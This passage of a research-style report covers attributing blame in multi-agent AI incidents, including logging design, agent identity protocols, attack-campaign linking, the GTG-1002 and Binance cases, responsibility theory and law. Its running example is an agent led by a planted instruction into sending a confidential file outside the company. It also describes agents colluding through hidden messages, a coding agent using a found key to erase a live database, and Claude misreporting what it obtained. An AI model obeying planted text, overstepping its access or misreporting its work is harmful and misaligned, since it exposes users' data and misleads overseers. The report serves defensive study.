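| Calls to a model | The text that R's model received, including the planted instruction, and its reply |
| Tool calls | R opening the document, and each executor sending the file |
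| Messages between agents | R's message to P |
| Writes to memory | The instruction, if R had stored it to act on later |
| Delegation | P giving the job to E1 and E2 |

The witnesses would not be AI agents, so they couldn't be made to follow instructions planted in text. They would keep their signing keys in a protected part of the processor, number and chain their entries, and publish hashes continually. They would also label text by source when it first arrived, and agents couldn't change the labels. The labels would be mainly for investigators, because in research that Sardianos and colleagues cite, text marked as untrusted still influenced agents.

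Before starting the agents, the company would publish a signed statement listing the channels it records, the channels it knows it doesn't record, and how long it keeps the data. If a log were missing after an incident, a court could then tell whether the company had lost it or had never promised to keep it.

The design limits what investigators may claim according to the evidence they have:

| Tier | Evidence | Permitted claim |
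|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account based on the trace | A hypothesis to investigate, which doesn't count as evidence |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proof that nobody altered entries or left any out of the numbered channels | A description of the recorded events, and advice on what to fix |
| E2 | E1, plus replays that support a causal link, with their margin of error and the extent of the search | That something caused the harm |
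| E3 | E2, confirmed by independent witnesses under separate control | That a particular principal was involved |

E1 evidence would let the company say that R's message reached P before P issued the job. The company would need E2 evidence to say that the message caused the leak, and E3 evidence to name R's supplier. When a language model picks a culprit from an ordinary trace, the finding is only E0, however well the model scores on Who&When.

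Much of this depends on decisions the company makes before an incident. Without sealed recording, investigators can't get beyond E0, however careful they are. If they can't run valid replays, they have to stop at E1. E3 requires a standing arrangement in which several organisations publish hashes of their logs and disclose the contents only under legal process.

The rules would prevent a company from accusing a supplier based on its own logs alone, but they may be too strict. Applied literally, they would probably leave the main findings about the Hugging Face attack at E0, because the agents could alter their own traces. But OpenAI and Hugging Face held separate evidence that matched, and OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. Because that admission was against OpenAI's interest, it is strong evidence of who the principal was, even if no witness sealed the logs.

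HANSARD is still only a design, and Sardianos and colleagues don't know whether a busy company could afford to record at all five points.

### Identifying the agent

An identifier has to distinguish between running copies of the same agent, as Reid and colleagues point out. E1 and E2 could share a model, a set of instructions and a password. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) therefore separates the identity of a trained model from that of a configured agent and that of a running instance. It treats the authority that a person or organisation delegates to the agent as a further kind of identity.

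In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% used shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If the executors shared a key, the mail system's log would show that someone used the key to send two copies, but not which executor sent each one.

One better method, used by the payments company Block, is to issue short-lived certificates to running programs after checking properties such as the software they contain. But R's certificate, like a signature, would remain valid after the outsider deceived R. An operator might also run hundreds of copies of a program on one credential, unless the credential were tied to a particular machine.

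Delegation is harder to prove. When *AI Identity* appeared in April 2026, no deployed protocol could prove which person had authorised an action after three or four handovers. The leaked-file case already has three handovers, from the employee to R, from R to P, and from P to an executor.

Agents commonly reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Otsuka and colleagues found that MCP left records scattered across the logs of individual tools, with nothing to connect a user's request to the calls that followed. A July 2026 revision partly addressed this by reserving fields for a trace identifier (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2026). Investigators can use the identifier to follow a call from one system to the next if every system passes it on, but it doesn't prove who sent the request. Programs also report their own names and versions. The protocol doesn't verify these, and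 the specification advises against relying on them for security.

The same revision removed session identifiers, so investigators can no longer rely on the protocol to link related requests. Model Context Protocol (2026) also deprecated the protocol's logging feature and now recommends separate tools such as OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does. Investigators probably lose little from this, because the feature let servers send messages about their operation and didn't provide a protected audit log. More helpfully, requests sent over the web must now include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway outside the agent's control can record which tool the agent asked for without reading the whole request.

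Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to give one another tasks, reached version 1.0 in March 2026. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that each task has its own identifier, and related tasks can also share one. An agent can publish a signed description of itself, so others can check that the description came from the claimed web domain. But a request has no field that names the operation, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text. If P sent E1 a job through A2A, the log would contain P's wording but no standard entry showing that P had asked E1 to send a file. A2A also doesn't define what a permission covers or how long it lasts. AGNTCY promotes its own identity system, so it has an interest in pointing out such gaps, though it quotes the specification on the main ones.

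Developers can add more through extensions. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes one that returns a list of the steps an agent took, including its calls to tools and other agents. If the other agents support the extension, their steps appear inside the first agent's list. This would provide many of the missing links, but only if every agent's software reported its steps accurately. *A2A Trust* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, proposes a common format for agents' identities and audit entries.

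Someone also has to keep the records consistent with one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this job to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. That would work for the company's own four agents, but independent agents that meet through a shared document may have no common operator.

### What a log can't settle

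A witness records only what passes through it. If two agents communicate through an unrecorded channel, their messages are never numbered, so they leave no gap in the numbering. Even on recorded channels, investigators may not recognise a message for what it is. OpenAI's agents talked through a software repository. HANSARD would have recorded their posts as tool calls, but unless someone realised that other agents were reading them, the graph would have lacked its most important links.

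Agents can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Sardianos and colleagues cite work by Motwani and colleagues on AI agents that could collude this way. Even a log that preserved every word would not reveal the hidden meaning. It might help to replay the interaction without a seemingly harmless message. If that prevented the harm, investigators would know that the message mattered, but they might still not know what it meant or whether its sender intended the effect.

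Agents' explanations of their own behaviour are another weak source of evidence. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a language model's written reasoning can misrepresent what determined its answer. Later research suggests that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. HANSARD would therefore keep an agent's explanation in the record but not use it to infer causal links.

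That is a sensible rule for causes, but investigators can still use an agent's explanation to decide what to test. Suppose R wrote that it passed on the instruction because the document seemed to come from a manager. An investigator could remove the manager's name and replay R's decision several times. If R passed on the instruction just as often, the explanation was probably wrong. Motives are harder to test. METR's findings about why agents joined the attack rely on the agents' written reasoning, so they are less certain than its findings about which agent posted which message.

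### Speed, storage and privacy

Recording an event takes little time. Nian and colleagues' tool, which also scans each tool call and checks it against the company's rules, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and less than 24 milliseconds in 99% of cases, while a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds that simple logging adds little delay, and that most of the delay comes from scanning content or asking another model to check an action. HANSARD's replays would take additional time, but only after an incident.

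Basic records are also small. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses 512 bytes per event as an illustration. A run with a thousand events would produce about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. At 512 bytes each, the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction would take up about nine megabytes. Full text takes far more space, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies links between events as the most expensive part to store and search at scale.

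Privacy may be the greater obstacle. To record everything the executors' models received, the company might have to put the confidential file in the log, which would give a thief another place to find it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes that each organisation store only a hash of the details of each tool call. An auditor could then check the log without seeing private data. But if nobody kept the original details, an investigator couldn't read the address from the hash. Anyone who obtained the log, including the investigator, could test a suspected address against the hash if they knew the other details.

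Hashed records still reveal who contacted whom and when. Otsuka and colleagues point out that investigators need to connect events across agents and over time, while protecting privacy requires keeping those events separate. They found no system that both supports investigation and protects privacy.

Companies can limit the risk by deleting text sooner than its hashes. The EU's AI Act requires some operators to keep logs for at least six months, which Sardianos and colleagues consider short, because intruders can go undetected for long periods and lawsuits take time. They suggest keeping the hashes for years. An investigator who later found a copy of R's message could then prove that it was genuine, but nobody could reconstruct the message from the hash alone.

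## How can separate attacks be traced to one attacker?

Even a complete record of the leaked-file case would end at the planted document, because the outsider never appears in the company's logs. An investigator may learn more about the outsider by comparing the leak with other attacks. If the same person had planted instructions for agents on another team or at another company, each attack might contain a clue that the others lack. Security researchers call a set of attacks by one attacker a campaign, and they linked attacks this way long before AI agents existed.

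### How analysts attribute conventional attacks

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three layers. At the technical layer, specialists work out how the intruders got in and what they did. At the operational layer, analysts combine these findings with other information and develop competing explanations of who was behind the attack. At the strategic layer, senior officials ask who was responsible and why, and look for weaknesses in the analysts' case. Conclusions tend to become less certain from one layer to the next, because the code used to break into a network rarely reveals the attacker's motive.

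Attackers save effort by using the same servers and code in several attacks, and this reuse provides many of the technical clues that link those attacks. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, shared key modules with a later program called Duqu. Few people had access to that code, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same authors wrote both. Code that many attackers use is a much weaker clue.

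Attackers' working habits can also give them away. When the United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, prosecutors pointed out that the hackers' software contacted its servers only during business hours in Shanghai, with a break for lunch. In another case, analysts found Spanish slang in the file names of a spying program. Rid and Buchanan warn that attackers can easily fake both kinds of clue.

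The choice of target may suggest a motive, since thieves want credit card numbers while spies want military plans. Governments can also use intelligence from sources other than the hacked computers. After intruders broke into American military and research networks in the late 1990s, investigators used informants, intercepted communications, and overhead photographs to check whether communications equipment had recently been installed at suspect buildings. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

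Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a judgment that no technical routine can calculate or fully automate. They recommend that analysts use words like "likely" to show how sure they are. The boundaries of a campaign also depend on the analysts' methods, so one company may see a large campaign where another sees a smaller one.

### Planted evidence

In February 2018, a program called Olympic Destroyer attacked networks at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, and wiped files. Some analysts noticed similarities with Chinese groups and with Lazarus, a North Korean group. Talos, Cisco's security research group, pointed out that unrelated attackers may look similar because they took code from the same source. Attackers also sometimes copy another group's features to mislead analysts.

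The most persuasive clue was the program's "Rich header", a block of data that Microsoft's development software adds to a program to list the tools used to build it. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the header exactly matched one in earlier Lazarus malware. According to SecurityWeek, the header matched no other files in Kaspersky's database.

In Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header*, Kaspersky's researchers showed that the header was forged. It listed components from Visual Studio 6, but the program referred to a Windows file that didn't exist when that version came out, and the program's start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. Somebody had copied the header from Lazarus. The researchers also found a version of the program with a genuine header, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on the Pyeongchang hotels. The attackers had probably been in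 a hurry and forgotten to fake it. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* records that the British government blamed Russia in October 2020.

The possibility of forgery can make this header much weaker evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that Lazarus programs always have it and that another group's program would have it by accident once in 10,000 cases. Finding it then multiplies the odds that Lazarus was responsible by 10,000. If there is also a 2% chance that another group would plant it, finding it multiplies the odds by only about 50. Measuring the header more accurately can't make up the difference, because the uncertainty is about what an opponent would do.

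Credit assignment avoids this problem because the designer of a training system knows which agents are in the team, can run the task many thousands of times, and usually gets data from agents that aren't trying to mislead anyone. Analysts of an attack have a single event, an incomplete list of suspects, and evidence that the culprit may have chosen to leave. The Shapley value doesn't help identify the culprit either, because it would assign the outsider the same share of responsibility for the leak whether the outsider was a teenager or a foreign government.

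### Linking attacks on separate agents

*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi et al., 2026) adapts the search for attackers' habits to attacks on AI agents. In the paper's example, a coding agent reads a comment telling it to send out a secret login key. Minutes later, a customer-support agent run by another team receives a reworded version, and then a data-analysis agent receives a third. The agents share no messages or memory, so a provenance graph would contain no path between them. Each team's security software detects one suspicious event and closes the case.

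The proposed method works at a shared proxy, a gateway that all the company's agents use. For each session, the proxy sees the prompt, the tools the agent called, whether each call succeeded, how much data it involved and when it happened. It can't see inside the model. The method turns each session into three sets of numbers:

- Structure covers which tools the agent used, in what order, and what it tried after a failure. For example, it might open a file, fail to email it, and upload it instead.
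- Timing covers the number of calls, the gaps between them, the length of the session and the amounts of data.
- Style covers short runs of characters in the prompt, which capture punctuation and turns of phrase.

The method compares two sessions on each set using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. It then takes a weighted sum:

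K = 0.6 × structure + 0 × timing + 0.4 × style

Two sessions with a structural similarity of 0.8 and a stylistic similarity of 0.3 would score (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.60. Park and colleagues chose the weights using examples whose campaigns they knew, and timing received no weight. Once the weights are fixed, the method needs no further labels.

No public dataset of such attacks existed, so Park and colleagues made one with 2,000 sessions, of which 70% were ordinary work, 15% were isolated attacks, and 15% belonged to campaigns. Language models wrote the attacks while playing invented attackers, each with an assigned writing style, preferred tools and type of attack.

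The main measure, pairwise AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of sessions from the same campaign scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from different campaigns. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | Pairwise AUC |
|---|---|
| Park and colleagues' weighted score | 0.82 |
| Structure and style with equal weights | 0.83 |
| Order of tool calls alone | 0.78 |
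| Wording of the prompt alone | 0.71 |
| Best adapted single-session detector | 0.52 |
| Best language-model judge | 0.51 |

The last two rows make the method look better than it is. The single-session detectors rate how dangerous a session is, and Park and colleagues treated two sessions as similar if their ratings were close, but two unrelated attackers can easily be equally dangerous. The language models processed the sessions in 40 batches of 50, so they couldn't link sessions in different batches. If the batches were random, only about 2.5% of same-campaign pairs would have been in the same batch. The simple comparisons of tools and wording are fairer baselines, and combining them with equal weights did as well as the tuned score.

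### What the score means when attacks are rare

By default, the AUC compares only sessions that belong to campaigns. A company would also have to pick those sessions out from ordinary work. The 2,000 sessions form 1,999,000 possible pairs, of which 1,728, or about one in 1,157, come from the same campaign. An AUC of 0.82 allows, roughly, a threshold that catches 60% of these true pairs and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. At that threshold, the company would flag about 1,040 true pairs and about 300,000 false ones.

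Even among the highest-scoring pairs, which an analyst would check first, only two of the top 20 and five of the top 100 were correct. That is far better than chance, but an analyst would still spend most of their time on false matches. Finding matches in real traffic is probably much harder, since 30% of the sessions in the test were attacks. If the same campaigns were hidden among 100,000 sessions, only one pair in about 2.9 million would be a true match.

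Park and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out ordinary sessions first and having people review the matches. If a perfect filter left only the 600 attack sessions, one pair in 104 would be a true match, and the same threshold would produce about 26 false matches for each true one. But a real filter would tend to discard the sessions that look harmless individually, which are the ones campaign-level analysis is most needed to catch.

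The AUC also fell, to 0.60, when the attacks being compared were of the same type, so much of the main result probably came from recognising the type of attack. Tests on traces from two real agent frameworks gave AUCs of 0.66 to 0.71. Removing the prompts from the logs, as a company might do for privacy, lowered the scores for the two simpler framework tests below 0.6.

The AUC fell only from 0.816 to 0.807 when attackers reworded their prompts, shuffled their tools and changed their timing. It also did not fall much when attackers knew which three kinds of feature the method used. Park and colleagues did not test attackers who could see the detector's scores and keep adjusting until the match disappeared. Such an attacker might also aim for a high match with somebody else's campaign, as the makers of Olympic Destroyer did.

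### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

A company that provides a model can see attacks on many victims at once. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that somebody was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

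The report describes in detail how the attack worked but gives no evidence for the link to China. It includes no server addresses, account details or working hours, and no comparison with earlier Chinese operations. Outsiders therefore can't check the attribution, which is the most serious criticism of it. Other companies also can't search their own logs for the same group.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold evidence, such as protecting the victims or its detection methods, and it shared information with the authorities and some of the affected organisations. Rid and Buchanan accept that publication can expose sources, but argue that it makes an attribution more credible and lets others improve it. Several companies and institutes worked out how Stuxnet operated by publishing analyses of different parts of it.

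The report's claim that the intrusions were connected deserves more confidence than its claim about who employed the operators. Anthropic could see Claude's work against all the targets, whereas each victim could see only its own network. Anthropic could learn much less from that work about who employed the operators, and it would have missed anything the group did with other models.

The operators falsely told Claude in their prompts that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude's records were also unreliable. It sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery. An investigator who trusted its notes would have overestimated what the group stole.

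### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, most of it within about 20 minutes. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor "with high confidence", and its competitor Chainalysis called the group the likely culprit, according to CBS News' *$6.3 billion Binance hack was likely work of North Korea*. The FBI blamed North Korea without qualification in an alert on 31 October, which Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) quotes.

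TRM's published reasons for blaming North Korea were mostly habits. Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* lists several that matched earlier thefts. The thieves paid for their preparations with small withdrawals from Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. They started preparing long before the theft, collected the necessary digital signatures in advance, and then used them in one burst. But they moved the stolen money differently. After stealing $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, the group mainly moved the money between blockchains, while this time the thieves used large trades and loans. This difference is only weak evidence that North Korea was not responsible, because the thieves were racing to exchange the money before companies froze it, which would have given any group a reason to change its methods.

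Binance published its own account on 3 November. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) describes how the attack developed. In June, an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered program that revealed the names of colleagues who worked on Binance's wallets. In September, the attackers offered another employee a fake job and had him download infected code as part of the interview. On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines. Nine days later, they used one engineer's stolen credentials on the other's computer to launch the theft.

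Binance has not said what the AI tool was or how the attackers used it, as HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes (the headline is in Australian dollars). If the tool acted with its normal permissions, its actions may have looked like routine work by Binance's staff. The published evidence for North Korean involvement comes from what the attackers did before and after they used the tool. Fake job offers are a well-known tactic of North Korean hackers, as TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (2026) explains, but that also makes the tactic easy for other attackers to imitate.

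The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance had already blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks that year, many using similar tactics. The similarity would support the attribution only if Binance had identified those attackers in some other way. If it suspected North Korea because of the fake interviews, the argument would be circular.

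The FBI listed 628 cryptocurrency addresses for companies to block but didn't publish the evidence behind its attribution, according to Monitorul de Galati's *FBI confirmă implicarea Coreei de Nord* (2026). It also named no individuals. TraderTraitor is the FBI's name for a type of North Korean activity, and IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) cautions that using the name for both thefts doesn't establish that the same people carried them out. The sister of North Korea's leader called the accusation a "grave political provocation". On the day of the alert, Donald Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea," according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026).

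Outsiders still have more evidence here than with GTG-1002. Anyone can trace the money on public blockchains, and two companies and the FBI reached the same conclusion. Their judgments aren't fully independent, though, because all of them compare new thefts with earlier ones they already attribute to North Korea, so a mistake about an earlier theft could carry over to this one.

### Do shared models and tools erase attackers' habits?

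If many attackers use the same models and tools, their attacks may start to look alike. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and its custom software mainly connected them to Claude. Rid and Buchanan's reasoning implies that such tools reveal little about who used them. A language model can also hide an attacker's poor grasp of a language by writing fluently, and their working hours by running through the night. In the Hugging Face attack, the victim's investigators couldn't tell from the agents' behaviour who they belonged to.

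Tests by Park and colleagues partly support this worry. In one test, each invented attacker wrote in two assigned styles, and several attackers shared each style. The researchers checked whether the method could match sessions by the same attacker in different styles, rather than sessions by different attackers in the same style. Matching by style alone scored 0.27, far worse than guessing, because it grouped sessions by style instead of by attacker. Matching by structure alone scored 0.69, and the full method scored 0.60.

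The structural result suggests that some attackers' habits can remain detectable even when they use the same model. When Park and colleagues generated new attacks using only Qwen or only Gemini, the method still scored 0.79 and 0.83. But they had built habits into the experiment by assigning each attacker preferred tools. Real attackers who let a model choose its own tools might leave much less identifying evidence. In a fair test, several people would attack the same targets with the same model, without being told how to behave.

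For now, people still make some of the choices in an attack. GTG-1002's operators had to approve the main steps, typically after reviewing Claude's findings for two to twenty minutes. Claude could work at any hour, but the approval times might still show when its operators were awake. The Binance thieves had to choose whom to deceive and how to turn the stolen assets into usable money.

Providers can also see accounts, payments and original prompts, which victims can't. Anthropic used 37 separate labels for the groups in its September 2026 report on misuse, so it evidently believes it can still tell many users of the same model apart. Outsiders can't easily check how accurate those distinctions are. An attacker who runs an open model on private computers would leave no such records, so investigators would have to rely on whatever traces reached the victims.

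## Who answers for the harm once the agents are known?

If nobody can identify the outsider behind the leaked file, the victims of the leak will probably seek redress from whoever ran the agents. They can't determine who that is, or whether that person could have prevented the leak, just from knowing that R, P, E1 and E2 took part.

### Along the chain of delegation

Suppose an employee asked R for a report on the document. R passed the planted instruction to P, P gave the job to E1, E1 called the company's mail tool, and the tool handed the file to an outside mail service. Several people and companies had some part in this, but their control, knowledge and power to intervene differed:

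| Who | What they controlled | What they knew | How they could have stopped the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The request to R | Nothing about the planted instruction | By refusing the transfer, if the system had asked for approval |
| Manager who set the permissions | Which files the executors could send, and where | That the agents read documents from outside | By banning outside transfers of confidential files |
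| Developer of the agents' model | Its training and safeguards | That planted text can deceive such models | By making the model harder to deceive |
| Team that runs the mail tool | Checks on outgoing mail | Whatever the tool logged about the file and the address | By blocking unfamiliar addresses |
| Outside mail service | Its customers' accounts | Who had opened the receiving account | By closing the account, probably too late |

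The employee started the chain but had almost no control over the rest of it. The manager had that control, but no agent's trace records the manager's decision.

R had no permission to send files, so it got the file sent by asking agents that did. Reid and colleagues call this a "confused deputy" failure, in which an agent acts on an unauthorised agent's request as if it were legitimate. Language models are prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing an agent's authority at each handover and checking it again before every sensitive action. If the mail tool had required proof that the employee wanted the file sent, E1 could not have provided it.

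Even inside one company, investigators may identify an agent but not its principal. The agent may use an account that several people share, or serve many people without recording whose task it was doing. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability in advance to a role, such as the system's owner or the person who approves its actions, so that it doesn't depend on finding a decisive agent afterwards. This settles who has to explain the leak, though that person may have had no realistic way to prevent it.

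### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this in 1980 as the "problem of many hands". Jiang and Naumov (2025) study a mathematical version in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. Each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and knows what the earlier agents did. An agent is responsible for a bad outcome if it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. There is a responsibility gap if no agent is responsible for the outcome, and diffusion of responsibility if more than one is.

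Their example of a gap comes from the death penalty. In many US states, a prisoner receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it, and the board decides first. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it, so the governor isn't responsible for the execution. The board isn't responsible either, because the governor might have refused even if the board had agreed. This leaves no one responsible, even if the prisoner was innocent.

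The executors are in the same position if the outsider plants the instruction where both read it directly. Once E1 has sent its copy of the file, E2 can't prevent the leak, and E1 couldn't have guaranteed safety by holding back, because E2 might have sent the file anyway. In the original story, R and P could each have guaranteed that nothing left the company, so there is diffusion instead of a gap. A gap is possible only because Jiang and Naumov consider only individuals. The game-tree approach described earlier would hold the two executors responsible as a pair.

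Changing the order of decisions can close some responsibility gaps, but swapping the executors wouldn't help. Adding a final check on outgoing mail would help, because whoever ran it could always block the transfer. In the original story, however, that check would make a third party responsible alongside R and P. Jiang and Naumov regard diffusion of responsibility as undesirable because people may blame one another or leave it to others to act.

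Their definition is based only on power, which leads to some odd results. In another of their examples, a driver brakes at a yellow light and a lorry hits the car from behind. The lorry couldn't have stopped in time, so its driver isn't responsible, but the car's driver is, because driving on would have avoided the collision. An employee who approves hundreds of transfers a day would likewise be responsible for any leak among them, although Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests can make approval a reflex.

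Checking a large system for these problems is also hard. If a compact formula describes the system, checking that it never produces diffusion is Π₂-complete, and checking that it never produces a gap is Π₃-complete. A Π₂ problem asks whether, for every choice of some values, there is a choice of others that works, and a Π₃ problem adds another "for every". Nobody knows an efficient method for either. Checking that a system avoids both problems is only Π₂-complete, so it is easier in theory than checking for gaps alone. Gaps are quick to find if a designer lists every possible sequence of actions, but the list grows exponentially with the number of agents.

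### When no agent is at fault

Sometimes the main fault lies in how people set up the system. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent working in a test system ran into a problem with its credentials. It found a key to the company's cloud storage in a file unrelated to its task and used the key to erase the live database. The agent caused the loss, but it could do so only because a file it could read contained a key that allowed the deletion.

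Faulty instructions can do similar damage. In one of Reid and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a company mistakenly lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasted several days, so it agrees to pay more than $10,000. The seller's agent has done nothing wrong. In another example, an attacker hides instructions in the output of a widely used tool, and within hours agents at dozens of unconnected organisations are following them.

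Harm can also come from interactions that nobody intended. Reid and colleagues describe sellers' agents that set prices in an online marketplace. Each agent learns that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its price rises. Prices settle well above the competitive level, although nobody told the agents to collude and their messages contain no agreement.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson's method for investigating accidents suits such cases. She treats an accident as a failure of control, not simply as the last event in a chain of errors. Investigators map who or what was supposed to keep the system safe, from managers down to machines, and how instructions pass down and feedback passes up. At each level, they ask what information was available and why the decisions seemed reasonable at the time.

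For the leaked file, they might find that the manager allowed outside transfers because customers needed them, that nobody told the manager when R began reading strangers' documents, and that P's designers assumed every message from R reflected an employee's request. Each decision could have been sensible at the time. Together, they left the company unable to tell a stranger's text from an employee's request.

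A method that must divide all the blame among agents can't produce that finding. An investigator who uses the Shapley value can add the manager as a player, but not the missing feedback between the manager and R's team. An investigator who uses Leveson's approach would identify the missing feedback and suggest a repair.

The approach is less useful for compensation, because it can list many contributing conditions without establishing who owes the victims anything. It can also draw attention away from deliberate wrongdoing. If E2 secretly worked for the outsider, the company should ask why its controls let E2 in, but somebody should still pursue the outsider.

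### Whose agents are they?

People may also disagree about which agents belonged to the company. Suppose a supplier built R and can change its instructions, but R uses the company's passwords and reads the company's mail. The company's security team would probably call R an insider because of its access, while its lawyers might call R an outsider because the supplier controls its behaviour.

Any division of blame depends on whether the investigator treats R as a player or as part of the environment. If R is part of the environment, its Shapley share passes to P and the executors. It is better to ask separately who gave R its access and who could change its behaviour. The company could be at fault for one and the supplier for the other.

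Reid and colleagues argue that organisations can prepare for such disputes by agreeing on common rules before they connect their agents. The rules could link each agent to a principal that the other organisations can verify, and require each organisation to sign the records of its own agents' actions, which would commit it to their accuracy. They could also set out how the organisations will resolve disputes and share liability. Without such an agreement, the company would hold only its own logs and would therefore struggle to reach the evidence tier HANSARD requires for naming the supplier.

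On the open internet, nobody has the authority to issue identities to every agent. A commercial platform can identify the agents it runs, but people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but according to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind them, or roughly one for every 88 agents.

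### How people judge AI as a cause

Judges and juries often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people do this when AI is involved. In five online experiments, participants in the UK and the US read a story about the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses and how much blame it deserved, among other measures. Between 52 and 56 people read each of the first three stories below, and about 80 read each of the last two:

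| Story | Human's average causal rating | AI's average causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells an AI to make money by hacking accounts, and it does | 82 | 62 |
| A person tells an AI to make money, and it chooses to hack accounts | 51 | 80 |
| An AI chooses both to seek money and to hack accounts | 48 | 78 |
| An AI tells a person to make money by hacking accounts, and the person does | 84 | 56 |
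| An AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses to hack accounts | 93 | 27 |

When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants rated the human higher, whether the human gave the order or followed it. When the instruction was innocent, they rated whoever chose to hack higher. But a person who made that choice scored 93, while an AI scored 80. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see AI systems as less autonomous than humans.

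Another experiment added the AI's developer, which had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the developer as a major cause. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, but those of the user fell, especially when the user had only asked for money. This doesn't support the common fear that people will blame the AI and excuse its developers.

Carro and Lagnado also described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, this description lowered the user's causal rating from 51 to 25 and blame rating from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. When the user had ordered the hacking, the split made little difference. A company might therefore look less responsible if it presents its system as many separate agents. The evidence is limited, because the study compared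 groups recruited separately, and participants in the second group were about eight years older on average.

None of the stories included an agent that an attacker had deceived, so they don't show how people would judge R or P. The participants also received all the facts and didn't have to decide anyone's liability.

### What the law requires

The law holds people and companies liable, not agents. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel in Washington where Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told companies, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company."

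The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs, human oversight and reports of serious incidents for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. But amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these rules (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to the law firm VdA, the rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028. Many agents will never come under them. For example, an agent that reports on documents wouldn't usually count as high-risk.

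The EU also abandoned the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove their cases by letting courts presume causation under certain conditions and order AI providers to hand over evidence. The European Commission withdrew it because governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the official notice to 6 October 2025.

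Some of the same ideas survive in the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, so victims have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. Under certain conditions, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) adds that a hacker's part in exploiting a vulnerability doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. Under the Shapley value, by contrast, adding the outsider as a player reduced everyone else's share.

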